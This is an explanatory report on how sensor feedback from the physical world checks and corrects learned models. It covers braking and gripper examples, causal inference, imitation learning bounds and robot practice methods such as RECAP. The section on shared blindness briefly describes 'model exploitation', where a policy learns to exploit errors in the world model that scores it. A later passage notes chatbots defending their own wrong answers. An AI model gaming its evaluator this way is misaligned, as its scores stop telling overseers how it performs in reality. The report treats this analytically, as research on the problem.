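# Sensor feedback from the physical world as a check on learned models

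## What does it mean for the physical world to check a learned model?

A learned model is a computer system that gets its predictions or behaviour by fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include language models, the controllers of many walking robots and the newer weather forecasting systems. Any of them can be wrong about the physical world, and the error may not be detectable from inside the model. A network with the wrong value for the slipperiness of a floor runs as smoothly as one with the right value. The correction has to come from outside the model, and one possible source is sensor feedback, which means carrying out an action, measuring what happens and comparing the result with the prediction. Text, video, simulation and expert opinion are usually cheaper, and researchers disagree about how far they can replace sensor feedback.

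A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a warehouse cart is moving at 2 m/s and its software has to predict where it will stop once the brakes lock the wheels. On a level floor the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number for how well the floor grips the wheels. From earlier stops the software has fitted μ = 0.6, so it predicts 4 / (2 × 0.6 × 9.81) = 0.34 m. The cart brakes, and a rangefinder reports 0.51 m. Solving the same equation for μ with the measured distance gives 0.4. The floor is a good deal more slippery than the model had it, perhaps because somebody has just mopped.

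Suppose the engineers test the model in a simulator instead of on the floor. They write down the same equation, set μ to 0.6 because that is what they measured when the floor was dry, and run the stop. The simulator returns 0.34 m, which matches the prediction to the centimetre and would do so in a thousand further runs. The simulator has no bug, but it uses the same mistaken value of μ as the model, so the agreement provides no information about the floor.

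If the software brakes 0.40 m before a wall, the model predicts that the cart will stop with 6 cm to spare. On the real floor, the cart needs 17 cm more than predicted to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.93 m/s.

### Predict, act, sense, compare, revise

The part of the cart's software that predicts the stop is a very small *world model*, a learned model that predicts what the system will observe next from the present situation and an action. The *policy* is the part that decides when to brake, and it chooses actions based on observations. A *rollout* is a sequence of actions and the observations that follow, real or predicted. A *real trial* means acting in the physical world and measuring the result with sensors. A *hand-built simulator* is a program that computes physical outcomes from equations and parameters that engineers chose.

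In these terms, the cart's correction has five steps. The model predicts 0.34 m, the cart brakes, and the rangefinder senses 0.51 m. The software then compares the two numbers and revises μ.

The prediction has to be definite and made before the result comes in. Almost any reading would be consistent with "the cart will stop fairly soon." *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that operate computers and robots, says the comparison requires both evidence of what occurred after the action and an independently specified account of what should have occurred. This report calls the comparison a *grounding check* when the thing predicted, and not the model, causes the signal that the prediction is compared with. The rangefinder's reading meets this condition, but the simulator's 0.34 m does not.

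Revising is harder than the cart makes it look. The survey separates judging an outcome from finding the cause of a failure, and the 0.51 m reading settles only whether the prediction failed. A speedometer that reads 18 per cent low would produce the same distance on a floor where μ really is 0.6, because the cart would in fact have been doing 2.45 m/s. Repeating the stop at other speeds would not help. Distance depends on v²/μ, so a proportional error in speed looks exactly like an error in friction. A stopwatch would tell them apart, since the slippery floor takes 0.51 s to stop the cart and the faster cart on the good floor takes 0.42 s. (Sensors go wrong in less convenient ways as well, which a later section takes up.)

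One reading doesn't fix the friction coefficient μ exactly. If the rangefinder is accurate to within 2 cm, any value from about 0.38 to 0.42 fits. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a method called safe policy improvement, which keeps every world model consistent with the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. If success means stopping short of the wall, braking 0.52 m away works for μ = 0.40 but fails for μ = 0.38, while braking 0.55 m away works across the whole range. The paper treats verification as continuous calibration between the learned model and the real environment, which seems right because the floor's friction may change the next time someone mops it.

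### Checking a model and giving its words a reference

"Grounding" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, count five notions of grounding in the literature: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. *Referential grounding* is whatever makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing in the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) frames it as the question of whether a model's states and outputs connect to entities, properties or states of affairs outside the model.

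The cart shows why this is a separate matter. The value 0.6 can be wrong only if it is taken as a value for this floor, so an error that sensors expose already presupposes that the number refers to something, at least for the engineer who reads it. Establishing what the number refers to does not correct the error. The loop that moved μ from 0.6 to 0.4 would also run the same way on a chip with no words in it, whatever a philosopher concluded about what its states mean. A section below covers the dispute over whether a language model needs sensory contact for its words to refer.

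Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a reward signal), pointed out that a robot can have knowledge thoroughly tied to its cameras and motors and still have no way to correct it (Sutton, 2001). In his example, a robot classifies something as a doorway and then cannot get through. Unless a test is attached to the attempt, the robot will make the same classification next time. Similarly, a visual chair detector relies on people to say which things were really chairs, but a robot that can try to sit and measure whether it succeeded can improve its detector without them.

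### Four questions to ask of a source of data

Not every signal can do what the rangefinder did, and a source can fall short in more than one way. Four questions sort most of the cases:

1. Did the thing that the model describes cause the signal?
2. Is the signal independent of the model's own errors?
3. Can the source supply a result for an action that the model has only just proposed?
4. Does the model change in response?

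The activity around a task can give a misleading impression of what caused a signal. For example, a software agent may run a dozen tools to reach an answer, then receive a score from a judge who compares the answer with a reference text. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training signals for language models, does not count that score as grounded in the environment, because it counts only outcomes tied to the resulting state. Even a signal with the right cause covers only what it measures. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a reward computed from the positions of objects, which captures the distance between them but not whether they are clean. Similarly, the cart's rangefinder cannot detect that a load slid off during the stop.

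Independence is harder to ensure, because separate software can still share the same error. In the cart example, different people wrote the simulator and the model, but both took their friction value from the same dry floor. The problem gets worse when a model is used to check its own predictions. Several recent robot systems use a world model to score the actions that a policy proposes, and *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls the characteristic failure "shared blindness", meaning that errors missed in prediction are also missed in scoring. A world model with μ = 0.6 would give a full score to the policy that drives the cart into the wall. A policy trained against such a model can also come to depend on its errors, scoring well in the model but performing badly in reality, which researchers call *model exploitation*. The survey's remedies are independent signals, explicit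 physical constraints or calibration against the real world. Self-criticism by a language model has the same weakness. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* says that it provides a useful loop of feedback and revision but does not guarantee any match with the actual environment.

A month's log of real stops meets both conditions so far, since the floor caused every entry and the model influenced none of them. But the log holds only the stops that somebody made. Suppose the policy now calls for braking from 3 m/s. The equation gives a stopping distance of 0.76 m with μ = 0.6 and 1.15 m with μ = 0.4. If the log contains no stop from that speed, extrapolating from slower stops only produces another prediction. The simulator gives a figure for any speed at once, which is most of its appeal. Measuring the distance on the real floor takes longer and could wreck the cart.

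The last question is more about the system around the signal than the signal itself. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with Patel, Sutton argued that large language models do not predict what will happen in any substantive sense, because they do not change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that they do adapt within a conversation: a model working on a mathematics problem will drop one approach and start on another. This is a weak example of checking against the world, since the model's own further reasoning prompts the switch. A better example would be typing the rangefinder's reading into the conversation. A capable language model can then redo the calculation with μ = 0.4, and will go on using 0.4 for as long as that text stays in its context. It will not have the reading in a new conversation unless somebody saves it.

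In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of Oak Lab, accepts that new context alters a model's state, but wants the weights, the numbers that training fits, to keep changing during use. One of his hosts objected that several self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed answered that their engineers must have built a simulator and then repeatedly found and fixed unacceptable gaps between it and the road. The *reality gap* is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs in the world. Javed concedes that simulation works for self-driving cars, but such a simulator improves only when people use feedback from the road to find and fix its errors.

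### From Brooks's robots to the "era of experience"

The best-known slogan for relying on the world is the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that "the world is its own best model", from *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He was responding to the AI programs of the 1980s, which mostly manipulated symbols for objects and relations and assumed that some perception system would supply a correct description to work on. Brooks argued that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a system needs to sense it "appropriately and often enough".

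Herbert, a robot built by Brooks's group, wandered around offices at MIT and took empty soda cans from desks. A laser system found a can and lined the robot up with it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controllers monitored the wheels and started the reach when the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. Brooks saw it as an advantage that no part of the robot had to form expectations about what would happen next.

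That makes Herbert an odd ancestor for the grounding check. It acts and senses but predicts nothing, so it has nothing to compare with its sensor readings and nothing to revise. It has almost no beliefs that could become stale, but it also cannot reject a bad action without trying it, which is a serious drawback when the action is driving at a wall. Brooks's own paper contains a hint that expectation can help. Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory, built maps of its surroundings, and when Maja Matarić added a form of expectation to its program, it could cope with getting lost and find its place on the map again.

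Sutton made prediction central again. His notes of November 2001 start from the worry that a system can't grow beyond what people can monitor if people have to keep its knowledge correct. He drew from this a *verification principle*, that an AI system can build and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. He acknowledged that verification takes work. "There is a book on the table" takes a moment to write down, but even a small part of verifying it involves the sights and touches of picking the book up. His later slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, develop the idea into a definition of knowing as predicting experience. Such knowledge can be tested by checking whether the prediction fits the experience that follows.

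In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed the principle as a research programme for the whole field. They criticise training on human *prejudgement*, in which an expert rates a proposed action before anyone has seen its results. An agent trained on such ratings, they argue, cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. They want agents to learn instead from *grounded rewards*, which are training signals that come from the environment and measure the action's effects. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and an agent working on global warming could learn from measured carbon dioxide.

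People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good is describing a consequence of the recipe, but an expert who approves of the recipe after reading it is not, because no cake existed when they gave their opinion. The eater's report is caused by the actual cake, as much as many instruments' readings are caused by what they measure.

They also make a broader argument from history. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. Moving beyond each stage required hypotheses, experiments and observed results. An agent cut off from that process, however sophisticated, would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They propose that agents build world models and keep correcting them when the models' predictions fail.

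This thought experiment is persuasive about civilisations but less so about individual learners. Somebody had to run the experiments that overturned Newton, but a student today can read the results in a book. Text records the outcomes of past checks, sometimes very well. It can't contain the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and the echo-chamber argument is strongest there. Silver and Sutton's evidence is also less physical than their rhetoric. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that used no sensors. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

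Even their list of grounded rewards includes some that don't come from sensors. For an agent that looks for stronger materials, they suggest measurements from a materials *simulator*, such as tensile strength or Young's modulus (a measure of stiffness). This differs from AlphaProof, which uses a proof checker. The checker determines what counts as a valid proof in its system, so its result comes from the very thing the agent is learning about. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* ranks formal verification among the strongest environment-grounded signals for a similar reason. A materials simulator doesn't determine how steel behaves. It is independent of the agent's mistakes, but it can be wrong about the metal in ways the agent can't discover from the simulator alone. Sutton was stricter in the 2026 conversation. Using the friction and wear in a robot's motors as his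 example, he said of the world that "any simulation of it is microscopic". By that standard, the materials simulator seems inadequate as a check unless somebody also makes the alloy and pulls a sample apart.

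## What can a model learn by acting that it cannot learn by watching?

The warehouse cart's log had a gap, since nobody had braked from 3 m/s. A log can also mislead about actions that it records hundreds of times. Suppose a robot arm in the same warehouse picks up parcels, and a human operator decides each time whether the gripper closes gently or hard. The log holds the grip and whether the parcel fell. It has no column for weight, which matters a great deal:

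| Parcel | Drops, gentle grip | Drops, hard grip | Gentle grips in the log | Hard grips in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5% | 2% | 90 | 10 |
| Heavy | 40% | 20% | 10 | 90 |

The operators can see which parcels are heavy, and they mostly grip those hard. On average, the 100 gentle grips produce 8.5 drops (4.5 light parcels and 4 heavy ones), and the 100 hard grips produce 18.2 (0.2 light and 18 heavy). A model fitted to the log will predict that a hard grip more than doubles the risk of a drop, although a hard grip is safer for both light and heavy parcels.

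If the engineers instead choose the grip by tossing a coin, on equal numbers of light and heavy parcels, gentle grips drop (5 + 40) / 2 = 22.5 per cent and hard grips drop (2 + 20) / 2 = 11 per cent. Hard grips now do better, the reverse of the earlier conclusion. The result changes because the coin toss doesn't depend on weight, whereas in the log gently gripped parcels were more likely to be light.

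An *intervention* sets a variable by acting on it, whereas an observation records the value the variable happens to take. Statisticians mark an intervention with a "do". P(drop | gentle) is 8.5 per cent, the drop rate among parcels that somebody chose to grip gently. P(drop | do(gentle)) is 22.5 per cent, the drop rate if the arm grips parcels gently whatever they weigh. The rates differ because weight is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the action and the result. The sensors reported every drop correctly, and a million more entries would only make the estimates of 8.5 and 18.2 per cent more precise.

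### Two warehouses with the same log

The gripper is an instance of a general result. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. "How often do gently gripped parcels fall?" is a question about seeing, while "How often would parcels fall if we gripped them all gently?" is about doing. According to the paper's *causal hierarchy theorem*, information from one level is almost never enough to answer all the questions of the level above. "Almost never" means that if a causal system were drawn at random from any smooth distribution over such systems, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for every system there is another that produces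 the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

The twin for the gripper is an imagined second warehouse where weight has no effect. Gentle grips drop 8.5 per cent of parcels, hard grips drop 18.2 per cent because squeezed parcels tend to pop out, and the operators choose between them arbitrarily. The log shows the same drop rates as in the first warehouse, but a coin-toss trial in the second would favour gentle grips. An engineer cannot tell from any analysis of the log alone which warehouse it came from.

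A bigger network doesn't help. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) proves that for any causal system there is a neural causal model (a set of causal equations with networks for the functions) that matches it on all three levels. It also shows that the hierarchy theorem applies to these models. A network can therefore represent the warehouse correctly, but fitting the log perfectly doesn't guarantee that it does.

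Records combined with assumptions can be enough to learn causes, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a ban on doing so. If the missing column were restored to the gripper log, an analyst could take the drop rate for gentle grips at each weight and average over the mix of parcels, which gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5 per cent, without running a trial. The analyst would have to assume that nothing else influenced both the operators and the drops, such as slippery wrapping that the operators could see, and couldn't confirm this from the log. Someone who already knows the full mechanism, as physicists sometimes do, can calculate the effect of an intervention.

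Acting can't fully show what would have happened if the model had acted differently, such as whether a heavy parcel that fell from a gentle grip would have stayed in a hard one. In randomized trials, gentle grips drop 40 per cent of heavy parcels and hard grips drop 20 per cent, so at least half of the heavy parcels lost from gentle grips, and perhaps all of them, would have stayed in hard ones. More trials of this kind can't narrow that range, because nobody can make the same grasp both gently and hard.

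### Copying an expert and drifting off course

Even a log with no missing columns can be inadequate for training a policy, because the policy's own actions take it to situations that the log doesn't cover. This is a familiar problem in *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Suppose the cart learns to steer from recordings of a skilled driver who keeps to the middle of the aisle. The recordings contain almost no views from 20 cm off the shelving. Sooner or later the learned policy makes a small error and the cart ends up that close to the shelving. The policy has seen almost no examples of what to do there, so its next error is likely to be worse.

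Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. Let ε be the chance that the policy errs in a situation the expert would meet, and T the number of steps. If a step can cost at most 1, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound εT² is 10. T is squared because the chance of making a mistake at some point, roughly εT, is multiplied by the up to T bad steps that can follow. In the simplest bad case, where one mistake makes every later step wrong, the expected number of bad steps is about 5, so the bound is about twice the expected number.

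Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary cloning. The learned policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. These labelled examples are added to the original recordings, a new policy is trained on all the data, and the cycle repeats. If a policy errs at rate ε in the situations it meets while driving, its excess cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the same numbers give a bound of 0.1 instead of 10. But u is small only when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If the mistake sends the cart down a loading ramp, u can be as large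 as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears.

Acting has a narrower role in DAgger than in the coin-toss trial. The learner's driving determines which situations enter the data, but the labels are still a person's opinion of what to do, the kind of signal Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. DAgger doesn't require anyone to measure whether the recommended action would have worked.

Later theory has complicated the contrast between 10 and 0.1. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, accept the squared bound for the cloning method that Ross and Bagnell analysed. They study cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a policy heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did, and which is also the usual loss for training language models. Their proof tracks the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. Up to the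 first disagreement both follow the same path, so it doesn't matter whose run one inspects. This chance shrinks as the number of demonstrations n grows, and it need not grow with the length of the run. The resulting loss is at most of order

R log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward that a run can earn and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, and the loss grows with T instead of T². They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, having the expert on call can't improve on this.

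The result requires a deterministic expert and a learner that can represent the expert's policy and shares parameters across steps. If the expert's choices vary at random, as human operators' choices do, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the run's length. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer runs did not worsen the cloned policies' performance. They still think interactive methods probably have practical advantages that current theory is too coarse to explain.

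Imitation is harder still for robots, because their actions are continuous. A clone can match "turn left" exactly, but it will never match a steering angle of 3.1724 degrees to the last digit. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the guarantee above requires a closer match than continuous actions allow. They construct systems in which the clone's error in use exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. These systems are stable, meaning that small disturbances die out on their own. The result holds for any training method that uses only the expert's data and returns a smooth, deterministic policy.

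The proof is similar to the example of the two warehouses. It pairs two systems that look the same in the demonstrations, but the corrections that stabilize one amplify disturbances in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly. In a simulation of such a system, random commands produced larger errors than the learned policies at first and smaller ones later.

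Some remedies don't require the learner to act during training. On the hard system, better results came from policies that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking") and from diffusion policies, which generate actions by a randomised process. Expert data that covers a wide enough range of situations also works. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pursues both chunking and more exploratory data, on the grounds that changing the learning procedure can't remove the problem. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself may be unstable, no method limited to watching avoids exponential error in the worst case.

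Behavior cloning can work well on a simulated walker and still fail on a system designed to defeat it, and neither result shows how often it fails on real robot arms. Current practice suggests that it fails often enough to matter. In his essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder says that robot laboratories now build their later stages of training on DAgger, and he doubts that people can keep supplying the corrections it needs for every new task.

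### When a model takes its own action as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an error that no amount of demonstration data removes. It affects *sequence models*, which predict the next item in a record from the items before it, as language models do with words.

In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's record, which doesn't include the prize's location, learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize, which is always true when the expert chooses. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, since the expert opened each equally often, and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

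The gripper log can produce a milder version of this problem. A sequence model trained on it might pick a gentle grip and then predict an 8.5 per cent chance of a drop. That figure is right when an operator who has looked at the parcel picks the gentle grip, because nine in ten of those parcels are light. The model picked its grip without any information about weight, so on an even mix of light and heavy parcels the real chance is 22.5 per cent.

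The error compounds over a longer sequence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert in their model plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and loses. If machine 3 is the best, an expert is six times as likely to play it, and a loss is a third as likely. The imitator treats its own play as an expert's, so it multiplies the two, and a losing play doubles the odds it gives to machine 3 being the best compared with any other given machine. In one of the three runs that they print, machine 1 was the best, but the imitator played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won 5 times.

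They correct this by treating the model's own past actions as interventions. The choice of machine 3 is then no longer evidence in its favour, and the loss cuts its odds to a third. In their words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". All three corrected runs came to favour machine 1. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. To train a model to behave this way, they let it act and have an expert who knows the hidden facts show what the expert would have done at each point. DAgger also requires an expert to do this, but for a different reason. It has little to offer a learner that already predicts its expert perfectly, whereas the bias corrected here remains however good the predictions are.

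The bias can also be negligible. If the observations reveal what the expert knew, the model's choice adds no false information. In the gripper example, a scale under the parcels would fix the bias. Vedder blames this bias for the way earlier chatbots defended their own wrong answers, by treating what they had already said as evidence.

### The kittens in the carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein studied a related question in kittens. They raised the kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the carousel round while its partner rode in it and received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow side and an apparent drop. The walkers distinguished the two sides, but the riders showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that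 an animal's own movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

In 1970, Hein and colleagues had each kitten walk with one eye open and ride with the other. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the eye they had used while riding, so general unresponsiveness from riding can't explain why the passive kittens failed.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original result. Walk and colleagues suggested in 1988 that the riders had paid less attention. They gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads, and both groups distinguished the cliff although neither had walked. The go-cart kittens had some control over their movement, but the toy-car kittens needed only something interesting to watch. Held's experiments on human adults had similar problems. His volunteers wore prisms that shifted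 their view, and they adapted when they moved themselves but not when an experimenter moved them. Several later studies, however, found adaptation under passive movement, and some found it with no movement at all.

Acting therefore seems to help animals learn to see, but it may not be necessary. It is unclear how far this applies to a network, since a network trained on video does not get bored and stop paying attention, as an animal can.

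### Learning from other people's experiments

Learning from records of deliberate experiments differs from the cases so far, in which a model watches people whose reasons are hidden. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to run new experiments successfully by reading about earlier ones.

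The experiments used artificial systems of five variables, A to E, with the causal links redrawn for each system. In the training records, an expert set each variable in turn, saw what changed, and used the results to push a target variable as high as possible. The learner was trained only to imitate these records, and D never affected E in them, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was the strongest influence on E. Acting for itself, the learner ran the experiments, found this link, and came close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than rules based on correlation did. In a ten-variable version, where a cue marked the five that mattered, it also experimented correctly on combinations of variables that the expert had never tested in the training records.

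Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, managed something similar. Researchers gave it four worked examples of a puzzle in which an undisclosed property (colour, shape or texture) determines the reward. The answer in each example was one of the same two properties. When the answer was the third, Chinchilla could still choose useful experiments and apply the results, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

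Pearl has argued that systems that only fit observed data remain at the level of association. Lampinen and colleagues answer that passive data can include the results of interventions. The experimental results in a scientific paper, for example, are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper.

This seems right, and it is consistent with the hierarchy theorem. The training records already contained information about the effects of acting, and the learner took from them a method of experimenting. It still had to intervene on each new system to discover that system's causal structure. In the warehouse, a published coin-toss trial on the same gripper and the same mix of parcels would be as good as one's own. It would not cover a gripper whose pads have since worn smooth, or a grip that nobody has tried. The artificial systems were also tiny, with no feedback loops and few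 possible experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect learners that train by acting to develop more robust strategies in general.

### Acting without reality

None of the arguments for acting depends on the environment being physical. Ross and colleagues demonstrated DAgger in a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, and Lampinen and colleagues ran their experiments entirely in software. Vedder credits trial and error on mathematics and coding problems with removing most of the chatbots' tendency to build on their own false statements, and he wants robots to learn mainly by trial and error inside simulators modelled on real scenes. The kitten that rode, by contrast, saw a real room and lacked only control over its movement.

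A source of data can therefore provide the benefit of acting without the benefit of reality, or the reverse. The operators' log was real but still misleading, because nobody had intervened. A simulator allows unlimited interventions, but its results can still be wrong. Suppose it makes gentle grips too secure, so that they drop 10 per cent of heavy parcels instead of 40 per cent, but has the other three drop rates right. A coin-toss trial in the simulator would remove the confounding completely and produce drop rates of 7.5 per cent for gentle grips and 11 per cent for hard ones. An engineer who relied on these results would choose gentle grips, and the warehouse arm would drop three times as many parcels as predicted.

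## How much do robots improve by learning from their own real trials?

A robot that practises a real task benefits from both choosing its own actions and observing their real results. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), for example, a policy for packing phones into boxes failed 25 of 120 test runs before a fleet of 96 robots practised the task, and 2 of 120 afterwards. Several teams have measured gains of this kind since late 2025. The cause of these gains is harder to establish, because the robots also learned from human demonstrations and usually from human corrections, and practice always adds training data.

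Learning from real trials used to require either a huge number of them or a narrow task. QT-Opt, a grasping system from 2018, learned from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). DayDreamer (2022) needed fewer real trials because the robot fits a world model to its experience and then practises inside the model's predictions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites DayDreamer as a demonstration that this method works on physical robots.

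In HIL-SERL (2024), a robot starts from a few human demonstrations and practises a single skill while a person corrects it. In the *WorldSample* (2026) experiments, HIL-SERL's success rate averaged 56 per cent across five real tasks and was 10 per cent on the hardest. The WorldSample method, which adds trials generated by a world model to the real ones, averaged 82 per cent and reached 42 per cent on the hardest task.

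### How a failed attempt changes the policy

RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, shows the mechanism well. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, applied it to a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Their model, π∗0.6, first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, in which people operated many kinds of robot. It then learned each target task from further demonstrations. Only after that did it practise, in a cycle of four steps:

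1. A two-armed robot attempts the task. The log records images from three cameras, the positions of the joints and grippers, and the commands. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts takes over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the *value function*, learns from all the attempts to predict how many steps remain before success. A failure counts as a very large number of steps.
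3. The software uses these predictions to label each recorded action as good or bad.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input. The robots then run the new policy with the label always set to "positive", and the cycle starts again.

The third step is the difficult one, because a mistake can cause a failure much later. Physical Intelligence's blog post about the work, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of an espresso-making robot that struggles to fit the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into the machine because it picked it up at the wrong angle.

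RECAP finds such mistakes by calculating an action's *advantage*. During practice, this compares the predicted number of steps remaining before and after one second of motion, which is 50 steps:

A = n_before − n_after − 50

Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 remaining steps as the gripper reaches for the portafilter. After a crooked grasp the prediction rises to 3,400, so the advantage is 3,000 − 3,400 − 50 = −450. After a straight grasp it falls to 2,900, and the advantage is +50. The crooked grasp gets a negative label before the robot has reached the machine, because similar grasps in earlier attempts led to long delays or failures. The cut-off between positive and negative varies by task, but the team usually set it so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own data counted as positive.

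The value function is also a learned model, so it can be wrong about which actions helped. But the policy learns only from actions that a robot or its operator carried out, so it has little chance to exploit those errors by producing untried actions that the value function overrates. Each round of practice also supplies new outcomes for retraining the value function. The log is less prone to the parcel gripper's missing-column problem because, when the policy chooses an action, the recorded images and joint positions include everything that influenced the choice apart from random noise. This isn't true when a person takes over.

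### What π∗0.6 gained from practice

Amin and colleagues compared the practised policies with the same model trained only on demonstrations. Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. The practised policies succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on all the main tasks except varied laundry, which was tested with a button-up shirt.

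The amount of practice was small compared with the original training. For espresso, the robots made 414 attempts alone and 429 with corrections. For folding T-shirts and shorts, four robots together made 300 attempts in each of two rounds. If every attempt ended within the 200 seconds allowed for a success, a round took at most 17 hours of robot time, or about four hours per robot, not counting resets. Throughput rose by 50 per cent over the two rounds. Assembling cardboard boxes in a factory improved more slowly. Each round took 960 attempts, 360 of them with corrections, and throughput fell after the first round before doubling in the second.

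The T-shirt result is good evidence for the value of real outcomes, since people only judged the results in those rounds and never corrected the robots. Corrections might not have added much, because the operators found it hard to correct a policy that was already nearly as fast as they were.

In another experiment, the team laid out an orange T-shirt in a way that often led the policy to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted only collar-up folds as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The main text attributes this to practice without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The training clearly removed this mistake, but it is unclear how much the corrections contributed.

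The conference version of *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) adds an ablation, which means repeating an experiment with one ingredient removed. A policy for T-shirts and shorts did worse when trained only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robots' autonomous attempts. This result is limited evidence, because the ablated policy had less data and may have had no corrections to learn from. According to the 2025 version, the task had none, so the ablated policy would have learned only from demonstrations, and the comparison would be between practice and no practice.

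More data can't be the whole explanation, though. The team gave the same T-shirt data to two other reinforcement learning methods, and both struggled to improve on the policy trained from demonstrations. Training on the same attempts with scrambled success labels would separate the value of knowing the outcomes from the value of having more recordings, but the team doesn't list this comparison.

### Practice across a fleet

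Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, come closer to that test. They had 16 two-armed robots practise eight tasks with one shared policy. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four were brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit juice and packing shoes, which usually take three to five minutes each. Each method had four hours of practice, or about 60 robot-hours across the fleet. On the long tasks, trained evaluators scored each step, giving half a point for a step that succeeded imperfectly or on a second try:

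| Training | Average score, long tasks |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.73 |
| RECAP, as this team implemented it | 0.77 |
| Learning while Deploying, before practice | 0.79 |
| Learning while Deploying, after practice | 0.91 |

HG-DAgger is a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the robot goes wrong. Here it learned from successful attempts and gained 0.05 over the demonstrations. Learning while Deploying gained 0.12 from the same amount of robot time, although it started from a higher score. Its policy learns from failures and partial progress as well as successes. A learned critic estimates how well an action will turn out, and training shifts the policy towards actions the critic rates highly. Nobody may have tried some of these actions before, and the robots test them in their next attempts.

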